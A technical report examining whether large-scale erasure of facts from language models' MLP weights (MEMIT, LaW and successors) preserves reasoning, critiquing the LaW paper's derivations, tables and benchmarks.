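# Does erasing thousands of facts from a language model's MLP weights leave its reasoning intact?

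## How do MLP layers store facts, and how can thousands be erased at once?

Knowledge washing means erasing a very large set of facts from a trained language model by changing its weights, while trying to keep the model's other abilities. People want to do this because models memorise private data, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge. Training corpora are too large to filter all of that out in advance, and retraining a model after each complaint costs too much, so the material has to be removed after training.

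In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) named the problem and proposed a method, LaW (Large Scale Washing), which they report leaves reasoning mostly intact. Other researchers who changed thousands of facts in a model found that its general abilities declined or collapsed. Both groups changed the same few matrices inside the model.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of numbers, called its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of blocks, and each block adds the outputs of an attention layer and an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) to them. The attention layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by an input matrix, applies a simple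 nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. After the last block, the model turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

In this literature, a fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). A model has the fact if it continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France". This format leaves out procedures, mathematics and spatial or temporal reasoning. Triplets are also directional, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" count as two facts.

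### The output matrix as a memory

The idea that MLP layers work as memories owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They interpret each row of the input matrix as a pattern detector. Each detector has a partner vector in the output matrix, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to how strongly the detector fires. They picked 160 of the 65,536 detectors in a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 text snippets that activated each one most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every detector. One in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. A single detector rarely determines the layer's output, though. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 detectors in a layer, and in at least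 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual detector-vector pair in it.

Later work on editing moved away from describing the layer one detector at a time. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treated the whole output matrix as one memory. There, and from here on, a key is the vector that enters the output matrix, and a value is the vector the matrix returns for it.

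They looked there because of an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model tended to lose the answer. Then they put back one clean internal state at a time to see which ones restored it. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. So they read a fact's key at the last token of its subject.

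*MEMIT-Merge* (2025) explains that, with that choice, only the subject and the words before it determine the key, because the relation comes later in the sentence. Every fact with Paris as its subject therefore has practically the same key, so editing one changes a value that the others may also depend on.

The mathematics is ordinary least squares. Suppose the layer has stored n associations, with the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. The best matrix W₀ for the job makes ‖WK − V‖² as small as possible, and setting the derivative to zero gives

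W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ, so W₀ = VKᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹.

This equation is a model of the layer. Transformers aren't trained by solving it, and nobody has a list of the columns of K and V. Any matrix can satisfy the equation, because if you choose keys that span the space and use the matrix's outputs for them as the values, the formula gives the same matrix back. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for whole MLP layers, including the gated type in current models. Any such layer equals a key-value memory of its own examples after correcting for the covariance of the keys. Being able to write a layer in this form therefore leaves open whether the columns are facts.

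*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives a rival account, based on small one-layer transformers trained on random pairings of subjects and attributes. These models stored the facts in the subjects' embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first block), and the MLP only selected the attribute that matched the relation. With suitably re-initialised embeddings, the frozen MLP handled an entirely new set of facts without retraining. These are toy models, and the evidence from large pretrained ones is preliminary. But if large models work partly this way, changing the MLP might prevent a model from outputting a fact without removing that fact from the model.

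### The MEMIT update

MEMIT is the method of Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. It changes thousands of facts at once by adding a matrix Δ to W₀. Put the keys of the facts to change into a matrix Kₑ and the values they should now return into Vₑ. The new matrix has to keep the old associations and fit the new ones, so the method minimises the sum of both errors:

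‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + ‖(W₀ + Δ)Kₑ − Vₑ‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(W₀ + Δ)(KKᵀ + KₑKₑᵀ) = VKᵀ + VₑKₑᵀ.

Multiply out the left side. One of its terms is W₀KKᵀ, which equals VKᵀ by the memory equation, so those two cancel. What remains is

Δ(KKᵀ + KₑKₑᵀ) = (Vₑ − W₀Kₑ)Kₑᵀ.

The bracket on the right is the residual R, the gap between the values the editor wants and the values the old matrix returns. Multiplying by the inverse gives the update:

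Δ = RKₑᵀ(KKᵀ + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹.

The method is practical because the old values V have dropped out, so all it needs from the old memory is KKᵀ, the covariance of the keys (uncentred, because the mean is not subtracted). An editor can estimate this by running ordinary text through the model and recording the keys. Meng and colleagues used 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The inverse exists as long as the sum contains as many independent keys as a key has entries, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimate that the original recipe uses about 44 million key vectors per layer and takes 36 hours on one graphics processor for GPT-J. They found that less than 0.3% of those vectors gave nearly the same editing scores, but they did not test how the smaller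 sample affected the model's other abilities, which are the concern of this report.

Running text through the model gives the average of kkᵀ over many keys, but the formula needs the sum over all n stored keys, and n is unknown. The method therefore multiplies the average by a chosen weight λ, which is in effect a guess at n. For GPT-J, λ was 15,000, so the keys for a batch of 10,000 new facts carry two-thirds as much weight, by count, as everything the layer held before. When Meng and colleagues raised λ, fluency and neighbouring facts stayed closer to the original model, but the edits were less successful.

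To find the wanted value for each fact, gradient descent searches for a vector that, when added to the hidden state at the subject's last token, makes the model produce the new object even when the prompt begins with various random words. Erasing a fact only requires changing the target from a new object to the end-of-text token, so that the model outputs nothing after "The mother tongue of David is". *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) uses a refusal as the target instead. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), notes that editing methods have become common baselines for unlearning, though their inventors built them to update facts.

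MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, because one large change to one matrix is riskier than several small ones. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8 in order. The edit to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, the edit to layer 4 closes a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 closes the remainder. MEMIT collects the keys again after each edit. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that this is because changing one MLP layer alters the input of every layer above it. MEMIT does not change the input matrices or the attention weights.

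### A worked example

In a small example, a memory has two inputs and one output, with weights W₀ = [1, 1]. KKᵀ is the diagonal matrix with entries 99 and 1, so the sample text used the first direction heavily and the second hardly at all. The fact to erase has the key (1, 1), and its target output is 0.

The old matrix returns 1 + 1 = 2 on this key, so R = −2. KₑKₑᵀ is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones. Adding it to KKᵀ gives a matrix with rows (100, 1) and (1, 2), whose determinant is 199. Kₑᵀ times the inverse is [1/199, 99/199], and multiplying by R gives

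Δ = [−2/199, −198/199] ≈ [−0.010, −0.995].

The new weights are about [0.990, 0.005], and the output on the key falls from 2 to 0.995. The weight on the common direction barely changes, while the weight on the rare one drops nearly to zero, even though the two contributed equally to the fact. This happens because the formula penalizes changes to a direction according to how much the sample text used it, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the rare direction. Anything else that relied on that direction is lost too.

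The output also stops about halfway to zero, because the method balances two errors. ROME, the earlier single-fact editor from the GPT-2 XL work above, treats the new value as a hard constraint, a difference that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) sets out. Changing λ moves the result between the extremes:

| Weight on the old keys | Common direction | Rare direction | Output on the key |
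|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 times higher | 0.998 | 0.818 | 1.817 |
| As above | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 10 times lower | 0.982 | −0.802 | 0.180 |
| Hard constraint | 0.980 | −0.980 | 0 |

A more thorough erasure pushes the rare direction past zero, while the common direction never loses more than 2%. Whether 0.995 would count as erased in a real model depends on how the other values score. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) defines a fact as stored when the layer's output scores higher against the right value than against any other, so a half-erased fact can still count as stored if all the other values score lower.

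### Batches, sequences and fact sets

A batch edit solves for all the facts in one update of the original weights, while sequential edits each update the already changed model. The two methods can produce different weights from the same requests. If an editor submits the toy request twice in one batch, the output falls to 0.662. If the editor instead applies the update twice in sequence with the same KKᵀ, the output falls to 0.495 and the rare weight drops to −0.490 instead of −0.324, because the second update does not account for the first one's key.

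*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) describes an intermediate schedule, sequential-batched editing, which applies a series of batches of up to 4,096 facts each. In theory, the gap between sequential and batch editing is avoidable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derived a sequential rule that reaches exactly the batch solution after every step. It keeps a running sum of all the keys so far and measures each new residual against the original weights, although rounding errors can still build up.

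zsRE, one of two fact sets that recur in these experiments, began as a reading-comprehension resource. For *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017), Levy, Seo and colleagues paid crowd workers to turn relations from the Wikidata database into question templates, such as "What is x's alma mater?", producing 1,192 templates for 120 relations. Editing researchers use a subset in which each record has a fact, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact to check for side effects. The side-effect check is weak because a randomly chosen fact is unlikely to be affected by an edit. In the GPT-2 XL experiments, every editing method scored between 23% and 25% on it, as did the unedited model.

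Meng, Bau and colleagues built CounterFact as a harder test. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false replacement, such as changing Percy Snow from a linebacker to a goaltender. The record also includes paraphrases and ten prompts about similar subjects, here other linebackers, whose answers should stay the same. These ten prompts can reveal spillover from the edits. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, 98.9% of the edits had succeeded, but the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one had fallen from 83.5% to 73.7%.

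Erasure removes a fact's true object, so it only applies to facts the model already has. Wang and colleagues counted a fact as known if the right answer appeared in the model's next ten tokens. GPT-2 XL met this test for 1,212 of the 19,086 facts in their version of zsRE and 3,680 of the 20,877 in their version of CounterFact. GPT-J met it for 1,951 and 5,702, respectively. So there were thousands of facts to erase, but far fewer than the dataset totals suggest.

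### The separability hypothesis

Wang and colleagues define reasoning as the capacity for tasks that do not depend on prior domain knowledge, such as mathematics or answering questions about a supplied passage. They hypothesise that knowledge and reasoning in a language model can come apart. To be worth testing, the claim needs a form that could fail, for instance:

*There is a change to a trained transformer's weights after which the model can no longer produce thousands of facts it used to produce, however one asks for them, while its scores on reasoning tasks that supply their own facts stay where they were.*

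The statement includes the words "however one asks" because of a finding in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) searched four models for small groups of attention heads and MLP neurons that supported one fact in one question format. In one representative case, switching off such a group cut accuracy on the fact in that format by 29% to 89%, but changed accuracy on it in other formats by at most 8%. If a model can no longer complete "The capital of France is", it may still answer the multiple-choice version, in which case the erasure hasn't shown that the model can reason without the fact. Testing the second half of the statement requires scores that were well above chance before the erasure, because otherwise they would have no room to fall.

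The hypothesis would be very doubtful if every method that erased facts thoroughly also lowered reasoning scores, and lowered them further as more facts were erased. One failed method would not refute it, since a better one might exist.

A stronger claim is that facts and reasoning occupy different parts of the network. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) predicts that disrupting recall circuits would impair factual recall but leave reasoning intact, and that disrupting reasoning circuits would do the opposite. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) makes a weaker prediction, that retrieval and multi-step computation may show different patterns across layers.

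Washing could succeed even if the stronger claim were false, because one MLP layer might serve both knowledge and reasoning along different directions. Wang and colleagues found that changing the output matrices can affect reasoning scores, and they suppose that some keys and values serve knowledge, some reasoning and some both. If so, a MEMIT-style edit would protect reasoning only to the extent that the directions reasoning uses are common in the Wikipedia text used to estimate the key covariance.

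## What did the knowledge-washing experiment do and find?

MEMIT can erase a fact by making end-of-text its new answer, but Wang and colleagues objected that this writes a new association into the matrix. A model's capacity is finite, so thousands of new associations may disturb its other abilities. Wang and colleagues wanted LaW to remove associations without replacing them.

### From refitting a layer to disturbing its outputs

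If an MLP layer is a least-squares memory, there is an obvious way to do this. Let K_w hold the keys of the facts to wash and V_w their values. The model already has these facts, so their columns should already be in K and V. Delete those columns, call what remains K₂ and V₂, and refit the matrix by minimising

‖(W₀ + Δ)K₂ − V₂‖².

This has a closed-form solution, but nobody can compute it, because nobody knows V₂, the values that pretraining left in the layer. MEMIT has the same gap and avoids it because the old values cancel. Here they cancel only partly. Taking the washed facts' share out of the memory equation W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ gives

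Δ = (W₀K_w − V_w)K_wᵀ(KKᵀ − K_wK_wᵀ)⁻¹,

which still contains V_w. The obvious stand-in for V_w is W₀K_w, what the matrix currently returns for those keys, and with that stand-in Δ is zero. The same thing happens when you fit a line to points: removing a point that the line already passes through doesn't move the line. So a refit would change the output for a fact only to the extent that the matrix had stored the fact inexactly.

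Wang and colleagues use the same stand-in, but in a different objective. They write the error on everything minus γ times the error on the washed facts, which equals the refit when γ is 1. After the substitution, and leaving out a constant, the quantity to minimise is

‖ΔK‖² − γ‖ΔK_w‖².

They remark that the balance between the two terms might be hard to strike. In fact this formula has no useful balance point. Doubling Δ quadruples both terms, so depending on γ the best Δ is either zero or infinitely large. They therefore turned one term into a limit:

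maximise ‖ΔK_w‖² subject to ‖ΔK‖²/‖K‖² ≤ β.

LaW changes the matrix's outputs for the washed keys as much as possible while keeping the change to its outputs on ordinary text within a budget β. Like MEMIT, it estimates KKᵀ from ordinary text. The paper describes taking each washed key at the last token of the prompt, such as "by" in "ChatGPT is developed by", whereas MEMIT takes keys at the last token of the subject.

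The new objective is to disturb an output rather than remove a memory, and it measures only the size of the disturbance. In the two-input memory of the worked example, MEMIT lowered the output on the washed key from 2 to 0.995. With a budget 10% larger than MEMIT's, LaW can lower the output to 0.946 or raise it to 3.054. Raising it satisfies the objective equally well but strengthens the fact.

The exact maximum is also a problem when there are many facts to erase, because it normally puts the whole change into a single direction of key space, the one that the washed keys use most relative to ordinary text. Facts whose keys barely overlap with that direction would survive.

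### Starting from MEMIT

Wang and colleagues found the optimisation very sensitive to its starting point. They start it from the MEMIT solution that makes end-of-text the new answer to every washed fact, and set the budget β to 1.1β₀, where β₀ is the amount that solution uses. LaW is therefore a MEMIT edit followed by a further optimisation that can raise the squared change on ordinary text by up to 10%, or about 5% before squaring.

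How much the model forgets depends mostly on where the optimization starts. With β fixed at 0.2 and a start from small random numbers, GPT2-XL still recalled 88.5% of the zsRE facts it had known and 91.6% of the CounterFact ones. With the same β and the MEMIT start, it recalled 0.1% and 12.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that optimization from the random start gets stuck in poor local optima. Another possible explanation is that the objective doesn't favour weakening facts over strengthening them, or spreading the change over many facts. MEMIT's solution already weakens facts and spreads the change. Starting from that solution also means that LaW's final weights build on the inserted end-of-text answers that the method was meant to avoid.

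LaW edits several layers in order. Before each edit, it tests the model on the remaining facts and drops those the model no longer answers correctly, so the optimisation can focus on the facts that still need erasing. On the largest fact set, GPT2-XL still recalled 19.3% of the facts with this re-checking and 24.0% without it. The re-checking also lowered the average reasoning score by 1.1 points.

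### The experiment

Wang and colleagues erased facts from GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using zsRE, CounterFact and Wiki-Latest, a much larger set they built. To make Wiki-Latest, they extracted triplets from a Wikipedia dump and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them as sentences containing the subject and the answer. They processed one million triplets and got 332,036 valid facts.

On the same ten-token test as before, GPT2-XL recalled only 26,896 of those facts (8%) and GPT-J only 40,182 (12%). The experimenters used LaW to wash only the facts each model recalled, so recall was 100% before washing. To measure reasoning, they averaged accuracy on three standard tests, LAMBADA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy.

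They compared LaW with six other methods. MEMIT was the only one with a closed-form update. The other five train the model by gradient descent:

- FT fine-tunes it on the fact sentences with end-of-text as the answer.
- ME-FT trains only on the answer's tokens and mixes in unrelated sentences.
- FT-UL trains on the true sentences with the sign of the loss reversed, which makes them less likely.
- SeUL reverses the loss only on the answer's tokens.
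- WOH, short for "Who's Harry Potter", first trains a second model to know the facts better and then pushes the original model away from it.

On Wiki-Latest, the results in per cent were:

| Method | GPT2-XL, facts recalled | GPT2-XL, test average | GPT-J, facts recalled | GPT-J, test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 51.1 | 100 | 65.6 |
| LaW | 19.3 | 48.3 | 13.9 | 63.9 (appendix: 63.2) |
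| MEMIT | 29.7 | 50.3 | 25.4 | 64.4 |
| FT | 4.5 | 33.1 | 1.6 | 48.7 |
| WOH | 46.7 | 29.1 | 0.1 | 17.3 |
| ME-FT | 0 | 19.8 | 0 | 17.2 |
| SeUL | 0 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| FT-UL | 0 | 16.8 | 0 | 16.7 |

Two of the three tests are multiple choice with about four options, so guessing earns about 25% on each, and a broken model scores zero on the third. An average near 17% therefore means the model is useless. Most of the gradient-trained models averaged at or near that level. After LaW removed about 21,700 facts from GPT2-XL and 34,600 from GPT-J, both models still averaged far above 17%.

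The failures of the gradient methods are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the collapse may come from training for too long. For several of these methods, Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes on every fact set. If the batches are the same size, a pass over 26,896 facts takes about 22 times as many updates as a pass over the 1,212 zsRE facts. SeUL did respectably on the zsRE facts, leaving GPT2-XL with 9.6% recall and a test average of 49.1%.

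MEMIT is the more informative comparison. For both models and all three fact sets, LaW erased more facts than MEMIT and had a lower reasoning average. On GPT2-XL with Wiki-Latest, it erased about 2,800 more facts than MEMIT, and its reasoning average was two points lower.

This could mean that LaW is better at erasing facts, or only that it erases more and preserves less in the same trade-off. Distinguishing the two would require MEMIT runs with weaker protection of the old keys (a lower λ), which would erase more. The paper gives one λ per model and fact set, from 20,000 to 100,000, and Wang and colleagues say these values washed well while mostly maintaining reasoning.

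The choice of λ also complicates comparisons across fact sets. On GPT2-XL, the average didn't change after the zsRE wash (1,212 known facts), fell by 2.2 points after CounterFact (3,680) and fell by 2.7 after Wiki-Latest (26,896). The damage grew slowly while the number of facts grew more than twentyfold, but λ was five times higher for Wiki-Latest than for the two smaller sets, and the wash was less complete. The experiment doesn't show how far the average would fall if the Wiki-Latest facts were removed as thoroughly as the zsRE facts.

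### Where the tables disagree

The GPT-J column contains errors. The main text gives an average of 63.9% after the Wiki-Latest wash, but the three scores in the appendix average 63.2%. The 63.9% figure is the average after the CounterFact wash, so someone probably copied it into the wrong table. If the appendix scores are right, GPT-J lost 2.4 points instead of 1.7, and its loss was twice as large as with MEMIT. The appendix may also contain an error, because it lists identical ARC-Easy scores after both washes.

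The recall figures for GPT-J on the smaller sets matter more:

| GPT-J after LaW | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE facts recalled | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| CounterFact facts recalled | 3.1% | 8.6% |

Another version of the paper by Wang and colleagues also gives the appendix figures in its main text. The test averages printed next to the lower recall figures are the averages of the appendix scores. If the lower figures come from a second, stronger wash, the paper reports no reasoning scores for that wash. It is safer to pair the averages with 4.5% and 8.6%.

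The paper also contains smaller errors. The caption of the main results table describes the reasoning column as accuracy on LAMBADA alone, but the numbers are averages over the three tests, as Wang and colleagues state on their conference slides. The main text lists one training pass for the unlearning baselines, while the appendix lists three for SeUL. For GPT2-XL, the recall figures and averages in the main comparison match the appendix to within a tenth of a point, so that model provides the firmer evidence.

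### How much erasure costs

Wang and colleagues varied the budget on GPT2-XL. All figures are in per cent:

| Budget | CounterFact, facts recalled | CounterFact, test average | zsRE, facts recalled | zsRE, test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1.05β₀ | 12.7 | 49.1 | 0.7 | 51.1 |
| β = 1.1β₀ | 10.9 | 48.8 | 0.5 | 51.1 |
| β = 1.2β₀ | 9.7 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 50.9 |
| β = 1.5β₀ | 6.6 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 50.1 |
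| β = 0.1 | 43.2 | 50.6 | 2.0 | 51.0 |
| β = 0.2 | 12.6 | 48.3 | 0.1 | 47.8 |
| β = 0.5 | 2.4 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 37.5 |

On CounterFact, more thorough erasure nearly always came with lower test scores. Reducing recall from 10.9% to 2.4% lowered scores by ten points. This pattern would count against the separability hypothesis if every method showed it.

The zsRE results suggest the opposite. With β = 1.5β₀ and with β = 0.5, the model recalled none of the 1,212 facts, yet its test average was 50.1% at one setting and 37.5% at the other. Since the same facts were gone both times, the extra 12.6 points of damage came from how much the update changed everything else in the model. Most of the damage is therefore avoidable for a small set of facts. Whether this holds for CounterFact is unclear, because no setting in the table erased all its facts with little damage.

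Wang and colleagues conclude that each layer needs its own value of β. A fixed β of 0.2 and the relative setting of 1.05β₀ left about the same CounterFact recall, but the relative setting kept the average 0.8 points higher. This may be because β compares the change in a layer's outputs with the size of its inputs, so the same β can correspond to a large disturbance in one layer and a small one in another.

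### Paraphrases, fluency and other facts

Recall on the original prompts could fall because the model no longer responds to that particular wording. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked the washed models paraphrased questions from zsRE and CounterFact:

| Paraphrased facts recalled, in per cent | Before | After MEMIT | After LaW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, zsRE | 67.9 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 46.3 | 19.6 | 12.7 |
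| GPT-J, zsRE | 69.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 50.6 | 26.2 | 14.9 |

The erasure extended almost completely to paraphrased prompts for zsRE, but less so for CounterFact. After LaW, both models retained more than a quarter of their CounterFact recall on paraphrased prompts, compared with about a tenth on the original prompts.

These are still short questions and completions. The experiment did not include multiple-choice versions of the facts or attempts to read them from the model's hidden states. The lack of hidden-state tests matters because LaW starts from MEMIT. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites experiments by Patil and colleagues in which facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT could still be recovered from hidden states and through rephrased questions. The survey classifies such edits as suppressing behaviour.

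In sample outputs, GPT2-XL completed "Magnus Carlsen, who holds a citizenship from" with "Norway" after MEMIT and "Denmark" after LaW, so MEMIT had failed to erase that fact. When asked which fictional universe Mister Miracle belongs to, the model output the end-of-text token after MEMIT and "None" after LaW. For a prompt about the language someone speaks and writes, the output was "iban chat". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a fluent washed model may make up answers. They suggest that instruction tuning could later train it to reply that it doesn't know.

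General fluency suffered little. The researchers measured log perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on 1,000 educational web pages. After the Wiki-Latest wash, it rose from 2.66 to 2.75 for GPT2-XL and from 2.31 to 2.42 for GPT-J. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity rose by about 9% and 12%, compared with roughly 6% for both models after MEMIT. After SeUL, log perplexity rose to 97 and 122, which fits that method's collapse on the other tests.

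The evidence on unrelated facts is much weaker. Wang and colleagues tested GPT2-XL on 1,000 other Wikipedia facts and scored its answers by QA-F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The unedited model scored 0.085. After LaW washed zsRE, CounterFact and Wiki-Latest, the scores were 0.085, 0.076 and 0.074, and MEMIT's were similar. The unedited model did so poorly on these facts that its score had little room to fall.

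QA-F1 also depends on output length, because extra words lower the score. On Wiki-Latest, GPT2-XL's recall fell by four-fifths, but its QA-F1 fell by only about half, from 0.373 to 0.174. This is probably because the washed model often stops right after an answer it still gets right, where the original model kept writing. Shorter outputs could hide a loss of unrelated facts in the same way.

A further check used the questions about neighbouring subjects that come with zsRE and CounterFact. The unedited models scored only 0.015 to 0.067 on these questions, and GPT2-XL's score on the CounterFact neighbours rose from 0.063 to 0.073 after washing. The differences are too small, and depend too much on length, to show whether LaW spared neighbouring facts.

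### The claim of disentanglement

Wang and colleagues interpret their experiments as showing that knowledge and reasoning can be separated, because LaW erased thousands of facts "without compromising reasoning abilities". They are more cautious in the introduction, where they say the model keeps its reasoning "to a reasonable extent", and in the conclusion, where they describe LaW as "mostly maintaining" reasoning and showing that disentanglement is possible.

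The careful wording fits the results better. GPT2-XL lost about 81% of the Wiki-Latest facts it knew and 2.7 of the roughly 34 points that separate it from a broken model, or 8%. That large difference needs an explanation, but the smaller loss is not zero, and it grows when the budget rises.

They also use "disentanglement" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. They propose that MLP layers are critical for both knowledge and reasoning, and they expect attention to matter less for either. They looked for new weights in the same matrices that would remove certain facts and keep the reasoning, so even a perfect LaW result would not show where in the model knowledge or reasoning is located.

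The researchers call LaW model-agnostic, but they tested it on only two GPT models, from 2019 and 2021. They also tried Llama 2, but could not get the good MEMIT solution that LaW needs as a starting point. MEMIT's edit success on the 7-billion-parameter version never exceeded 0.75, compared with at least 0.96 on the GPT models. They suspect that they used the wrong layers, the wrong λ or unsuitable text for the key covariance.

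### Replications and successors

No independent replication of LaW appears to exist as of December 2026. The code is public, and Ecosyste.ms' *Large Scale Washing* (2024), a catalogue copy of its instructions, lists commands for both models and all three fact sets. The GPT2-XL commands all use the same settings file, but the paper reports a different λ for Wiki-Latest, so anyone repeating that wash, the largest, may have to set λ by hand.

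*Editing as Unlearning* later compared methods on two newer models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and found that MEMIT and ROME could leave a model unusable after unlearning. This is worse than what Wang and colleagues found with MEMIT, and it suggests that MEMIT, which LaW builds on, is less dependable outside the GPT models. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests more editing algorithms and more strategies for removing knowledge.

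The closest successor in method is *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It also edits MLP output matrices and makes end-of-text the new answer, but unlike LaW, it requires the new output for a washed key to have no component along the old outputs. It enforces this by multiplying the matrix by a projection that removes the directions in which the old outputs lie. LaW's objective allows an edit to amplify a fact's original signal, but this projection makes that impossible.

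The projection changes everything the layer outputs, and each independent fact uses up one of the hidden state's few thousand directions. The exact method therefore suits small sets, and Lin and colleagues tested it on 50 facts at a time. For 1,000 facts, they switched to gradient descent on a related objective that protects the keys of ordinary text. On Llama 3.2 3B with CounterFact, that version lowered the average probability of the original answer from 22.1% to zero, compared with 13.8% for MEMIT. For paraphrased questions, the probability fell from 19.6% to 5.1%. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 20.6% to 12.4%, a larger drop than with MEMIT.

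The same method did poorly on zsRE, where the probability fell only from 33.8% to 25.3%. Lin and colleagues report that ZeroUnlearn left scores comparable to the original model's on six general tasks, two of which test whether one sentence follows from another. They did not use LaW as a baseline, and their largest set is a small fraction of Wiki-Latest.

Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, provide reasoning scores on newer models, though for much smaller erasures. They tried to remove everything a model knows about one entity, such as Jackie Chan, by collecting facts about it, paraphrasing them and applying a MEMIT-style update. A penalty keeps the changes for the different prompts pointing in a common direction. They did this for 100 entities, each on a fresh copy of the model, and averaged the results.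 BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, served as the reasoning test:

| Scores in per cent | Questions about the entity | Related facts | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 79.6 | 90.7 | 42.3 |
| after MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 40.0 |
| after their method | 15.9 | 72.2 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 67.9 | 79.7 | 45.2 |
| after MEMIT | 31.9 | 72.2 | 47.1 |
| after their method | 19.8 | 64.7 | 45.1 |

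Removing a single entity lowered Llama 3's reasoning score on BBH by an average of 3.6 points but barely changed the score of Llama 3.1, a closely related model. Both models got worse at recalling related facts. Han and colleagues did not run LaW either, and they tested sequential erasure on only five entities, so their results can't show what happens after thousands of facts are erased.

*Digital Metabolism* (2026) has the larger goal of unlearning facts to leave a core of pure logic. It argues that forgetting does only bounded harm to reasoning, based on an assumption about the gradients of the two losses. The motivation for this assumption is that factual recall activates entity-specific neurons in early and middle MLP layers, while reasoning uses attention patterns and late layers. Wang and colleagues expected the opposite about attention, and their scores changed when they edited only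 MLP matrices.

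## Do the tests behind that result measure reasoning?

Wang and colleagues based their claim about reasoning on the average of three standard tests. By their definition, a reasoning test should need no prior domain knowledge. A diagram in their paper gives a simple example: a model reads a > b and b > c and should conclude that a > c. None of the three tests consists of problems like that.

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* defines reasoning more broadly, as deriving information by composing or transforming what is available, through steps such as inference, calculation or comparison. By that definition, a model is reasoning when it recalls a fact and draws a conclusion from it. The narrower definition suits knowledge washing better, because if a test needs stored facts, the score falls in the same way whether the erasure removed the facts or the ability to use them.

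### What the three tests contain

In LAMBADA, a model reads a passage of about six sentences from a novel and predicts its last word. In one passage, the narrator begs Sergei not to put chains on them, and the model must predict that he puts down the "chains". Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the word from the whole text and none of up to ten people guessed it from the last sentence alone. About one passage in 25 survived. They used unpublished novels to limit how much world knowledge could help.

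LAMBADA therefore fits the narrow definition fairly well, but it usually requires only slight inference. In more than 80% of the passages, the missing word appears earlier in the text, and 48% of the missing words are names. A model can often succeed by working out which character or object the sentence refers to.

HellaSwag gives a model the start of a scene and four possible endings. In an example from *HellaSwag* (2019), a woman chases a dog around outside, trying to give it a bath. The right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. Choosing it takes common sense about dogs and baths, which may or may not count as domain knowledge.

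A bigger problem is that models can often pick the right ending without seeing the scene. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the question text and found that about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. The right endings come from existing texts, but an early language model wrote the wrong ones, many of which make no sense. Pythia 1B, the tested model with the full score closest to GPT2-XL's, scored about 46% with the question and 37% without it. Guessing gives 25%, so more than half of its margin over guessing came from the endings alone.

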